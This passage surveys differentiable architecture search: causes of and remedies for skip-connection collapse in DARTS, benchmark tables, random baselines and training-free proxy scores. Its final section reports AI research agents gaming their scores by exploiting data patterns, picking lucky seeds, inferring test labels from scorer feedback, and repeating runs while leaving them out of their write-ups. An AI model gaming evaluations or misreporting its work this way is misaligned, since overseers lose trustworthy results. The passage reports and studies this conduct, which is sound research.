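Over seven searches, the designs averaged 97.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only slightly better than the 97.33% they averaged without the added loss. When the team added the same loss to DARTS and kept the softmax, the search chose even more skip connections. This is good evidence for the competition account, because the same pressure toward firm decisions did no harm once the operations were independent.

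The ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret because independent gates let one layer keep both a skip connection and a convolution, which DARTS doesn't allow. With seven operations, each layer has $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations instead of seven choices. Some of the gain from 66.4% to 75.6% may come from this larger set of designs.

Zhou and colleagues argued that independent gates aren't enough. Their theory predicts that most gates would open, so discretization would have to remove many operations that the network relied on. Their method, PR-DARTS, uses random gates that can close completely and minimizes

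$$L_{val} + c_1 L_{skip} + c_2 L_{other} - c_3 L_{path}$$

$L_{skip}$ and $L_{other}$ are the average probabilities that the gates for skips and for other operations are open. $L_{path}$ measures how likely operations with weights are to connect every node to the next one, so subtracting it rewards deep cells. Without that reward, the search tended to produce shallow ones. The penalty on skips, $c_1 = 0.01$, was twice the penalty on other operations.

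PR-DARTS searched for 200 epochs and produced a design with an error of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10. After a search of that length, ordinary DARTS had no operations with weights left in its normal cell. The result shows that the remedy works, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a heavier penalty on skip connections should help under any theory in which DARTS overrates them.

### An extra skip connection that fades away

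*DARTS-* keeps the softmax and adds a second skip connection to every edge, outside the competition:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \beta x + \sum_o p_o\, o(x)$$

Here $p_o$ is an operation's share, and $\beta$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 during the search. The idea is that a skip connection both helps the search network train and is a candidate for the final design. The extra skip takes over the job of helping the network train, so the candidate's share should depend more on how well it suits the final design.

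To check that training by itself favors strong skip connections, the team let training adjust the strength of those connections in ResNet-50, a hand-designed residual network in which no operations compete. The strength ended up close to 1 after 40 epochs, whether it started at 0, 0.5 or 1.

The convergence formula from Zhou and colleagues gives one reason the extra skip helps. Without the extra skip, doubling the candidate skip's share from 0.15 to 0.30 quadruples its squared factor in the formula. With the extra skip at $\beta = 1$, the same doubling raises the factor from $(0.15 + 1)^2 = 1.32$ to $(0.30 + 1)^2 = 1.69$, an increase of only 28%. The candidate skip therefore has much less influence on training speed.

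Higher starting values of $\beta$ gave lower average errors. In S3 on CIFAR-10, the average error over three searches was 4.58% with no extra skip, and 3.11%, 3.04%, 2.76% and 2.65% with starting values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. This trend is stronger evidence than a comparison with and without the extra skip. But it doesn't entirely fit the convergence argument, because a value of 0.1 changes the formula only modestly yet gave most of the improvement. Part of that improvement could be chance, since the searches with no extra skip varied a lot.

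The next table compares average test errors, in percent, over three searches for each method.

| Dataset and space | DARTS | Stopping on curvature | Fading extra skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, S1 | 4.66 | 3.05 | 2.76 |
| CIFAR-10, S2 | 4.42 | 3.41 | 2.79 |
| CIFAR-10, S3 | 4.12 | 3.71 | 2.65 |
| CIFAR-10, S4 | 6.95 | 4.17 | 2.91 |
| CIFAR-100, S1 | 29.93 | 28.90 | 23.26 |
| CIFAR-100, S2 | 28.75 | 24.68 | 22.31 |
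| CIFAR-100, S3 | 29.01 | 26.99 | 21.47 |
| CIFAR-100, S4 | 24.77 | 23.90 | 21.75 |

The version with the extra skip also beat random search in all eight rows. On NAS-Bench-201, where DARTS had collapsed to 54.30% accuracy, its designs averaged 93.80%. Searching for 200 epochs no longer caused a collapse. In the full DARTS space, an average of 7.3 of the eight operations in the normal cell had weights after 200 epochs, and the error was 2.71%, slightly worse than the 2.59% after 50 epochs.

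The search with the extra skip did less well in a later test. In *Enhancing the Robustness, Efficiency, and Diversity of Differentiable Architecture Search*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2022) removed the pooling and zero operations from the usual list, leaving four kinds of convolution and a skip. Error rose from 2.82% to 3.90% for the search with the extra skip, and from 3.08% to 4.05% for ordinary DARTS. S2 and S3 also offer convolutions and skips, but only one kind of convolution. Four similar convolutions on each edge may split their share among themselves, so that the skip ranks first.

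### Removing or limiting skip connections

A more direct remedy is to leave skip connections out of the search. When Chu and colleagues did this with DARTS, no other operation dominated the designs, not even pooling, which also has no weights. This supports the idea that skips have a particular advantage. But the designs were only slightly better, with an average error of 3.12% compared with 3.24%, because good networks need some skips.

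Li and colleagues removed skip connections from the search and put them back afterward. They argued that a search network of eight cells is too shallow to show where a much deeper network needs them. In their method, the strongest operation entering a node keeps all its channels, weaker ones keep fewer in proportion to their shares, and skip connections fill the remaining channels. For example, if two operations have shares of 0.3 and 0.2 and there are 36 channels, the weaker one keeps 24 and a skip connection fills the other 12.

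The average error was 2.75% with this refilling and 3.38% without any. With refilling, the error stayed between 2.67% and 2.85% for searches of up to 1,000 epochs, so taking skips out of the list of candidates prevented the collapse even in a search 20 times the usual length. The search network still contained skips, because the team also used the extra skip from *DARTS-*, but the search could not select a skip for an edge. The method also no longer searches for the positions of skips, because people chose a formula that sets them.

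Some methods go further and limit the number of skip connections. P-DARTS, a 2019 variant that deepens the search network in stages, fixes the number in the final cell at two. DARTS+, by Liang and colleagues, also limits it to two. The next table shows how much of the result comes from that number. The first three rows are from Chu and colleagues, and the last two are from *DARTS-*.

| Method | Average error on CIFAR-10 (%) |
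|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.24 |
| Random designs with two skips | 2.99 |
| Random designs with two skips and at least 500 million multiply-adds | 2.86 |
| P-DARTS with its usual restrictions | 2.81 |
| P-DARTS without the two-skip rule or dropout on skips | 3.52 |

Randomly generated designs with two skip connections beat the designs that DARTS found by searching. Also requiring a minimum amount of computation brought the random designs within 0.05 points of P-DARTS, a gap much smaller than the variation between designs. Without its restrictions, P-DARTS did worse than both groups of random designs. The teams trained their networks separately, so small differences mean little, but most of the quality evidently came from the restrictions.

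Restrictions like these make reasonable use of what people know about CIFAR-10. They are less useful in a program meant to design networks for unfamiliar problems, because someone has to know the right number already. They also prevent only one kind of failure. A limit on skips wouldn't have stopped DARTS from choosing noise in S4, or from filling five of six places with max pooling in the stereo-depth cell.

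### Replacing the validation loss

The remedies so far leave the validation loss as the main quantity that the search minimizes. Fil, Ru and colleagues (2021), in *DARTS without a Validation Set*, replaced it with the sum of the training losses over $T = 100$ steps:

$$TSE = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(f_{\theta_t}(x_t), y_t)$$

TSE stands for "training speed estimate", $\theta_t$ is the network's weights at step $t$, and $f_{\theta_t}(x_t)$ is its prediction for an example whose correct answer is $y_t$. The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the data before learning from any of it. The logarithm of that probability can be split into a series of predictions, each made after learning from the earlier examples:

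$$\log p(D) = \sum_i \log p(d_i \mid d_1, \ldots, d_{i-1})$$

A model does well on the sum of its training losses if it quickly learns things that help it predict new examples. For Bayesian linear regression, this sum provably gives a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. For neural networks the connection is only suggestive, and it weakens after the first pass through the data because the network can then score well by memorizing images it has already seen.

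On NAS-Bench-201, this search avoided the skip collapse and chose a design with 92.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10. DARTS averaged 65.38% there in the results that Fil and colleagues cite. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, at 68.13% against 60.49% for DARTS. There was no improvement on a reduced version of ImageNet, where this search reached 36.60% and DARTS reached 36.79%.

On NAS-Bench-1Shot1, a benchmark whose three search spaces contain no skip connections, the new objective then failed in the opposite way, by producing overly deep cells. It reached 91.86%, 90.15% and 87.87% in the three spaces, while DARTS reached about 93.3% in all of them. In the third space, the new objective's designs only got worse as the search went on. Both methods chose mostly 3×3 convolutions, but DARTS connected them in the shallowest possible cells. This bias toward shallow cells, which can be a weakness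 elsewhere, helped DARTS here.

Fil and colleagues consider their result evidence against the theory that skips win by speeding up training. An objective based on training speed should favor them even more, but in the original DARTS space it often chose no operations without weights at all. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because of how they computed the gradient:

$$\nabla_\alpha TSE \approx \sum_t \frac{\partial L_{train}^t}{\partial \alpha}$$

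This formula measures how the blend affects each loss while the weights stay fixed. It leaves out the blend's effect on later learning, which the speed theory is about.

A simpler explanation for the many convolutions is that the search now evaluates them on the same images used to train them. An overfitted convolution looks worse than it is by validation loss and better than it is by training loss. Both failures would then come from the gap between how well a convolution's current weights fit the training images and how useful it would be after proper training.

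### Which diagnoses survive

Curvature is the weakest explanation. Fil and colleagues found that on NAS-Bench-201 it rose under both objectives, although the designs got worse under the validation loss and better under the new objective. In the third space of NAS-Bench-1Shot1, it rose as DARTS's designs improved and fell as the other search's designs got worse. Rising curvature can warn of the skip collapse in ordinary DARTS, but it isn't a general sign of a bad design.

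The competition account has much better support. Independent gates, an extra skip outside the softmax and the removal of skips from the candidates work differently, and each prevented the collapse in most tests. But an unfair advantage of skips over convolutions can't explain the failure in S4, where no edge offers a skip. Adding the fading skip there still cut the average error from 6.95% to 2.91%. Without a path around them, convolutions in S4 may train so badly that they do more harm than the noise operation.

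Overfitting of the ordinary weights also remains a plausible explanation. Unlike competition, it explains the effect of the L2 penalty, and both explanations could be true. DARTS rates an operation by what it contributes with its current weights and alongside the other operations currently on the edge. The rating can be wrong because another operation is making the contribution instead, because the weights have overfitted, or both.

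The depth of the search network also matters, though its effect is less consistent. With 20 cells instead of eight, DARTS chose even more skips in S2, as many as 16 out of 16 across the two kinds of cell, as the alignment account of Movahedi and colleagues predicts. In the full DARTS space, however, the deeper search network gave slightly better designs, with an error of 2.89% instead of 3.00%. When Fil and colleagues ran the search based on training loss, it chose a moderate number of skips with 20 cells and none with eight, so the right number depends on depth, and a limit of two can't suit every network.

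Jha and colleagues found that the ranking of search methods depends on the search space, so none of the remedies has proved best in general. A more thorough way to end the competition is to train the search network without adjusting any architecture weights and evaluate the candidates afterward. Wang and colleagues often got better designs when they kept all the shares equal. *HERCULES*, a survey of architecture search by Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), describes a common approach that trains the search network once and then fine-tunes its weights to evaluate candidates. Separating training from choosing keeps them from interfering with each other, but the program still has to rank the candidates by a score that takes less computation than retraining them all.

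## Rankings of whole design spaces by cheap scores

A search measures only the designs it visits, so its results can't show how well its score ranks the rest. Some researchers have trained every design in a small space and published the accuracies as a table. Anyone can use the table to compare a cheap score with retrained accuracy across the whole space, or to repeat a search hundreds of times without training the designs it returns.

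### A table of 15,625 trained designs

Several results in earlier sections come from *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), one of the most widely used of these tables. Each of a cell's six edges can be zero, a skip connection, a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution or average pooling. Only 6,466 of the 15,625 cells are distinct, because some compute the same function. *NAS-Bench-201* trained every cell for 200 epochs with the same settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which is made up of ImageNet photographs from 120 classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. It then ran ten search methods. The next table gives test accuracies in percent.

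| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, first and second order | 54.30 | 15.61 | 16.32 |
| Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 54.30 | 15.61 | 16.32 |
| Random search with shared weights | 87.66 | 58.33 | 31.14 |
| Random search with brief training | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| Evolution with brief training | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| Best cell in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

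In every run, DARTS ended with a skip connection on all six edges. Such a cell only adds up copies of its input. The network still gets 54.30% on CIFAR-10 because fixed layers before and between the stacks of cells contain convolutions. The reinforcement-learning search of Pham and colleagues reached exactly the same accuracy on all three datasets, so it almost certainly ended with the same cell.

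The creators point out that the settings of DARTS were chosen for a different search space, which may explain its failure. GDAS, another gradient-based method, reached 93.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The creators also ask users not to restrict particular operations, for example by limiting the number of skip connections, because anyone can look up the best cells and adjust a method to find them.

The successful random search trained each design for only 12 epochs and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after those 12 epochs had a correlation of 0.90 with final test accuracy. This proxy works this well only if the learning rate falls to zero within the short run. When a 200-epoch run was stopped early, the correlation was 0.74 after 12 epochs and 0.79 after 100.

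Validation and test accuracy agree closely across the whole space, but *NAS-Bench-201* reports a much weaker correlation among the top designs. A bad cell can be 40 points worse than the best, a gap that almost any measurement will detect. The best cells differ by only a few tenths of a point, so random initialization or the choice of validation images can change their order. A high correlation over the whole space may mostly reflect how easy it is to tell bad designs from decent ones.

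### Random designs as a baseline

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of comparison with random designs. Random sampling draws one design and returns it, so it measures how good the search space is. Random search draws many designs, evaluates them and returns the best. White and colleagues note that a random search that evaluates $k$ designs can be expected to find one in the top $100/k$ percent of the space, so 50 designs should be enough to reach the top 2%.

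Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that earlier papers had compared their methods with weak random baselines. For language modeling on Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, Liu and colleagues had tried eight random designs. Li and Talwalkar used the same two GPU-days to try more than 300. They trained all of them briefly, then repeatedly gave the best quarter four times as much training. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 59.4 to 56.4. The best published result for DARTS, Liu and colleagues' search method, was 55.7.

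They also introduced random search with shared weights, which Zela and colleagues later used as a baseline for DARTS. It trains the shared weights on one randomly drawn design at a time. In the language experiments, each run then scored 2,000 random designs. After four runs and a round of retraining, the best design had a perplexity of 55.5. A repeat with different random seeds gave a worse perplexity of 56.5, so the lead over DARTS could be chance. The method also performed about as well as DARTS on CIFAR-10. DARTS's use of gradients through a blend of operations had therefore added little on either of the benchmarks used to develop it.

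Other comparisons gave similar results. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) found that the designs chosen by leading searches performed, on average, about as well as randomly selected ones. It also found that weight sharing distorted the ranking of designs so much that it no longer reflected their true performance. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) tested eight methods on five datasets and found that the designs they chose rarely did much better than the average design in the same search space. It attributes most of the reported gains to better training procedures.

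Sharing weights can make a search choose worse designs. The two random searches on NAS-Bench-201 differ mainly in how they score designs, and the one with shared weights was six points worse on CIFAR-10. The effect was mixed elsewhere. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) describes a search space where weight sharing helped, but a run that used it had only a 61% chance of beating a random search of the same duration.

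Weight sharing has done much better in some larger spaces. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), Bender, Liu and colleagues searched for ImageNet networks that had to run within a fixed time. Their program trains one sampled design at a time and uses reinforcement learning to adjust how often it samples each option. In a space of about $10^{21}$ designs, it reached 76.3% validation accuracy, compared with 75.6% for the best of 250 random designs. In a space of about $10^{43}$ designs, the figures were 76.6% and 74.9%. Each search took about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random designs.

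The average random design had an accuracy of 74.1% in the smaller space and 71.7% in the larger one. A search has more to gain when typical designs are mediocre. When random designs are hard to beat, most of their quality may come from people having chosen a good search space.

### Searches on fractals and noise

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *UnrealNAS*, tested whether DARTS needs real data. They ran it separately on CIFAR-10 photographs, computer-generated fractal images and random noise, each with random labels. They then retrained the chosen designs on real images. On CIFAR-100, the average error was 17.23% for the design from photographs, 16.42% for the one from fractals and 17.54% for the one from noise. A DARTS design from real data, which they also retrained, had the same 17.23% error as the design from photographs. On ImageNet, all three designs beat the published DARTS result.

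The DARTS space contains many good designs, which partly explains the result. The published tables include no random designs trained in the same way, so it is unclear how much searching with random labels contributed. The search may also have measured something useful, because a network that quickly fits random labels is easy to train, and ease of training also helps on real tasks.

Dong and colleagues checked this by comparing the ranking of designs by training accuracy on the unreal data after 50 epochs with their ranking by final accuracy on CIFAR-100. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of designs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.58 for noise, 0.60 for fractals and 0.64 for randomly labeled photographs. A tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

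The searches on unreal data also avoided the skip collapse. With real data, the number of skip connections had climbed to six soon after epoch 57, but on unreal data it stayed moderate for 100 epochs. The data may not be the reason, because Dong and colleagues also removed the penalty on large weights and used mirrored copies of the training images for validation. An overfitted convolution can do well on mirrored copies of images it has memorized, so the result fits the overfitting explanation, as the search by Fil and colleagues did.

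### Scores from untrained networks

A program computes a training-free score, also called a zero-cost proxy, from a network with random weights, usually in a few seconds. Most of these scores need one small batch of data. *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* (2024) explains that the data is used only to calculate the score, never to update the weights.

One of them, synflow, uses no data at all. It comes from research on pruning, which removes unneeded weights from a network. *ProxyBO* (2021) gives the value for a single weight $\theta$, and adding these values up gives the score of the whole design:

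$$\text{synflow} = \sum_\theta \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\,\theta$$

To get $R$, the program makes all the weights positive, feeds in an input of ones and adds up the outputs. In a simple network, $R$ is then the sum, over every path from input to output, of the product of the weights along that path. If a network is a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, then $R = 6$, each weight contributes 6, and the score is 12. Adding a second identical chain alongside it doubles the score to 24. The score tends to grow with the number of paths and the number of weights on them. It doesn't depend on the task, so a design gets the same score whether it will classify animals or X-rays.

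Jacobian scores are based on how a network responds to different inputs. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (2021) uses networks with ReLU activation functions, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For each image, the program records which ReLUs are on or off as a string of ones and zeros. Images with the same string go through the same linear function, so the network can't easily learn to treat them differently.

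If the network has $N$ ReLUs and the strings for images $i$ and $j$ differ in $d_{ij}$ places, the program builds a table with entries

$$K_{ij} = N - d_{ij}$$

and takes the logarithm of its determinant as the score, often called nwot. For two images and ten ReLUs, the determinant is $10^2 - (10-d)^2$. If the strings differ in two places, it is 36. If they differ in five, it is 75. A higher score thus means that the untrained network already separates the images better. But a network with 20 ReLUs whose strings differ in ten places has a determinant of 300, although the same proportion of its ReLUs differ. Like synflow, the score partly measures size.

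### How well the scores rank designs

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) computed 13 scores for designs on 28 tasks, each a combination of a search space and a dataset. The tasks included classifying scenes, solving jigsaw puzzles and predicting the layout of a room. In all, the paper reports 1.5 million scores for almost 45,000 designs.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a score puts the designs in the same order as their accuracy and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Two of the 13 scores were simple baselines, the number of parameters in the network and the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The operation count and nwot had the highest correlations overall. Some more elaborate scores ranked designs well on NAS-Bench-201 but did worse on average elsewhere than either baseline. All the scores did poorly on a few tasks,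 including room layout.

In September 2026, *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) compared about 20 scores in four search spaces, with similar results. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the scores.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench, sizes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| synflow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
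| nwot | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.756 |
| CoRA, scores only | 0.927 | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.747 |
| CoRA, with some training | 0.946 | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.894 |

In the last space, the wiring is fixed and only the layer widths vary. Parameter count does very well there, better than AZ-NAS and the scores-only version of CoRA, both of which combine several measurements. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score robustly beats parameter count everywhere, although in their own results ZiCo, which measures how steady the gradients are, beats it in all four spaces, but only narrowly in the last.

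CoRA's biggest improvement there comes from training about 6% of the designs for about 15% of the usual number of epochs, which takes roughly 1% of the compute needed to train the whole space. It uses the results to correct errors in the training-free ranking, including for designs it didn't train. In the space that varies only widths, this raised the correlation from 0.747 to 0.894.

Krishnakumar and colleagues also found that a small amount of training makes the scores much more useful. They used 100 fully trained designs from NAS-Bench-201 to train a model that predicts accuracy. Its predictions had a rank correlation with true accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 0.64 when it was given only a description of each cell, and 0.91 when it was given only the 13 scores. The scores evidently contain a lot of information, but a program needs some real results to learn how to use it.

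### Which designs the scores favor

Krishnakumar and colleagues looked for biases in the scores by measuring how strongly each one correlates with simple features of a design. The next table shows a selection of the results. Cell size is the number of operations in a cell, not counting the zero operation. The last two columns are for the original DARTS space.

| | Cell size, NAS-Bench-201 | Skips, NAS-Bench-201 | Skips, DARTS space | Parameters, DARTS space |
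|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Number of parameters | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.32 | 1.00 |
| Number of arithmetic operations | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.35 | 0.99 |
| synflow | 0.57 | −0.14 | −0.20 | 0.62 |
| nwot | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.21 | 0.95 |

Many scores favor large cells, but large cells also tend to be more accurate. On CIFAR-100, only synflow and one other score correlated more strongly with cell size than accuracy did. The preference for size is more clearly excessive in the DARTS space, where nwot has a correlation of 0.95 with the number of parameters and accuracy has a correlation of only 0.47.

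Most of these scores are biased against skip connections, whereas DARTS is biased toward them. In the DARTS search space, nine of the 13 scores gave lower values to designs with more skips, although those designs were slightly more accurate on average. A search that maximized one of these nine scores would be unlikely to end in a cell made of skips. It would be more likely to leave out useful skips and return a larger network than necessary.

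Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to remove the biases by dividing each score $f(a)$ of a design $a$ by the feature $b(a)$ that it favors:

$$f'(a) = \frac{f(a)}{b(a) + C}$$

The constant $C$ controls how much dividing the scores changes the ranking. With $C = 1$, the divisors for cells with two and six operations are 3 and 7. With $C = 100$, they are 102 and 106, so the ranking barely changes.

Removing a bias completely made the score worse in all five cases they list. Synflow's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on CIFAR-100, and nwot's fell from 0.49 to 0.03 in the DARTS space. Partial removal raised the correlation by at most 0.03, even though they tuned $C$ using the true accuracies. A preference for size causes some of the score's errors but is also part of why the score works, so dividing by size removes useful information along with the bias.

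Leaving out a misleading score can help more. CoRA drops a score if its ranking clearly contradicts the consensus of the others, which can be checked without knowing any accuracies. It dropped a score in only one of the four spaces, NAS-Bench-101, where doing so raised the correlation from 0.628 to 0.664. The check depends on most of the scores being right. If they all shared a bias, they would agree, and the check would not detect the problem.

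### Choosing the best by a noisy score

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, both follow bell curves, and a program picks the best of 1,000 designs by score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of the chosen design is the correlation times its score:

$$0.5 \times 3.2 = 1.6$$

The chosen design is thus about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average design, while choosing by true quality would have gained 3.2. As usual with regressional Goodhart, the score overstates how good the chosen design is, but the design is still good. A random search would have to fully train about 12 designs to match it.

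More searching still helps in this case. With a million designs, the highest score is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected quality rises to 2.4. Each additional design adds less, but the expected quality never falls. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why a search such as DARTS produces worse designs as it goes on.

Real accuracies don't follow a bell curve exactly. In the largest space that Bender and colleagues searched, random designs averaged 71.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. On a bell curve, the best of 250 would be expected to exceed 76%, but it was 74.9%. Good designs seem to have similar accuracies near an upper limit, which makes choosing among them harder than calculated.

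*ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, September 2026) tests the noise model directly. It ranks the designs in NAS-Bench-201 by each score and counts how many of the true top 100 on CIFAR-10 are among the score's top 200. The score nwot had the highest rank correlation, at 0.775. If its errors were ordinary noise, its top 200 should have included almost half of the true top 100, but it included none. A random selection of 200 designs would include one or two, and the top 200 by synflow, which had a lower rank correlation, included 22.

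The nwot score therefore makes systematic errors at the top of its ranking. This may be because it increases with the number of ReLUs. Every convolution in this space comes with a ReLU, so cells with convolutions on all edges should score highest, but some of the best cells include a skip connection. That would be an example of extremal Goodhart, because adding convolutions usually improves a cell but adding the last few doesn't.

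A ranking that averaged all 13 scores also found none of the top 100 designs, because many of the scores measure nearly the same thing and share the same errors. The full ZAPS method found 52 of them. It selects scores that differ from one another, trains 200 designs in stages, and uses the results to decide which designs to train next.

Still, the best design in nwot's top 200 was only about 0.8 points less accurate than the best in the space. That gap is slightly larger than random search's, which was about 0.6 points, but far smaller than the 40 points that DARTS lost.

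A ranking can also be excellent overall but have a poor design in first place. When Yang and colleagues used CoRA's final ranking to choose one network on CIFAR-100, in the space that varies only widths, the top design had an accuracy of 67.60%. It ranked first because its early training curve was misleading. Partially training a shortlist from the training-free ranking and choosing from the results gave a design with 70.24% accuracy, close to the 70.74% of the best design on the list.

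### From disappointment to degenerate designs

A score produces degenerate designs when it has a systematic bias toward some feature and the optimizer can keep adding more of that feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell with $k$ skip connections among its eight operations has a true accuracy of

$$Q(k) = 97 - 0.1(k-2)^2$$

and that a proxy adds one point for every skip, so $S(k) = Q(k) + k$. The best cell has two skips and an accuracy of 97%. The proxy is highest at seven skips, where the accuracy is 94.5%. There is no noise in this example, so repeating the measurement and averaging the results would give the same wrong answer.

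The bias does more harm when the optimizer can choose from a wider range of cells. An optimizer limited to cells with one to three skips picks three and loses 0.1 points, while one that can adjust every operation picks seven and loses 2.5 points.

A random sample may miss the poor designs that a score rates highly. If a program picks each of the eight operations in a DARTS cell at random from the seven candidates other than zero, the chance of getting at least seven skips is about 1 in 118,000. A test on 1,000 random designs, like those of Krishnakumar and colleagues, would almost certainly include no such cell, so the measured correlation could be high even if the score rated all of these cells highest. In NAS-Bench-201, the all-skip cell that DARTS chose is one of 15,625 cells.

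The results on NAS-Bench-201 fit this account. Random search with shared weights scored 100 random designs and chose cells with an average accuracy of 87.66%. The reinforcement-learning search of Pham and colleagues also used shared weights, but it optimized the score instead of choosing from a random sample, and it ended at 54.30%. This collapse doesn't require competition within a blend, because the search doesn't blend operations the way DARTS does. The comparison is imperfect because the reinforcement-learning search also determines which designs are used to train the shared weights, so a design that is ahead early gets more training, which can put it further ahead.

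## Case reports of AI agents that develop training methods

The searches described so far could only choose among designs in a space that people had defined in advance. A research agent is a language-model system that proposes, runs and reports machine-learning experiments by itself, so it can change the data, the training procedure and the number of attempts as well as the network. It still works toward a proxy score that someone else has chosen. When an agent games this proxy by raising its score without doing the intended work, researchers usually call it reward hacking.

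Several teams published detailed accounts of AI agents that develop training methods in 2026. Most are case reports covering a few runs on one task. They can show how a score diverged from the quality it was meant to measure, but they lack the repeated, controlled comparisons that exist for DARTS.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. In the main task, the strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

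The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

$$PGR = \frac{A - A_{weak}}{A_{strong} - A_{weak}}$$

Here $A$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the agent's method, $A_{weak}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $A_{strong}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60%, the strong model gets 80% with correct labels, and the strong model gets 75% with the agent's method, the score is 0.75.

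Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. They shared findings and code, and each began from a different broad research direction. Nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and scored lower.

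The agents never saw the test labels, but they could send predictions to a separate program for scoring as often as they liked. As the team acknowledges, this turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is not a held-out result. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and took the same shortcuts.

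Some shortcuts relied on patterns in how the team had assembled the data, which predicted the right label without the weak model. Agents also trained the same method with many random seeds (numbers that set the chance elements of a run), kept the luckiest result and built the next model on it. Others used the scorer's feedback to infer the labels of individual test examples. Nobody on the team had predicted any of this, and when the team blocked one shortcut, the agents found another.

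The data regularities appeared mainly in two other tasks, checking solutions to math and coding problems, so the team ran its main search on chat preferences. The 0.97 therefore probably doesn't depend on those regularities, though lucky seeds and the scorer's feedback could have inflated it.

To find out how much of the progress was real, the team applied two methods from the chat task to math and code, adjusting only their settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both, while the other worked on math but failed on code. The second method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. It therefore depended on a condition that happened to hold in the chat task, where the search was run, though that doesn't necessarily make it a cheat.

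The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and trains on the corrected labels. It had scored 0.78 in the search, but at production scale it improved results by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team suspects its implementation was at fault, because it tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. This failure to transfer doesn't prove that the method can't work on a large model.

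A common defense against shortcuts is to test on data that differs from the training data. Each of the three tasks included such an out-of-distribution test, but on math and code, some methods that exploited regularities in the data passed it. The coding test used harder problems from the same collection, so a regularity in how the solutions had been produced could easily hold for them too. Such a test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data, and test designers can't ensure that for shortcuts they haven't thought of.

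### Repeating a run until the score rises

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, a test in which the research group Epoch AI compared agents' work with a single human invention. That invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing training procedure to improve on. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced the human method.

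Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. A score that ignores training time makes a slow method look better than it is.

Both agents had also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Because the candidates were all essentially the same, picking the highest score did not find a meaningfully better one, whereas selection on noisy scores usually still picks a fairly good candidate. If an unchanged method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average score 1.9 points above the method's mean.

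People discovered this by reading the transcripts. In its transcripts, Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). It mentioned the runs only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described at length mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Someone who read only the write-ups would have had no good way to tell that the gains came from chance.

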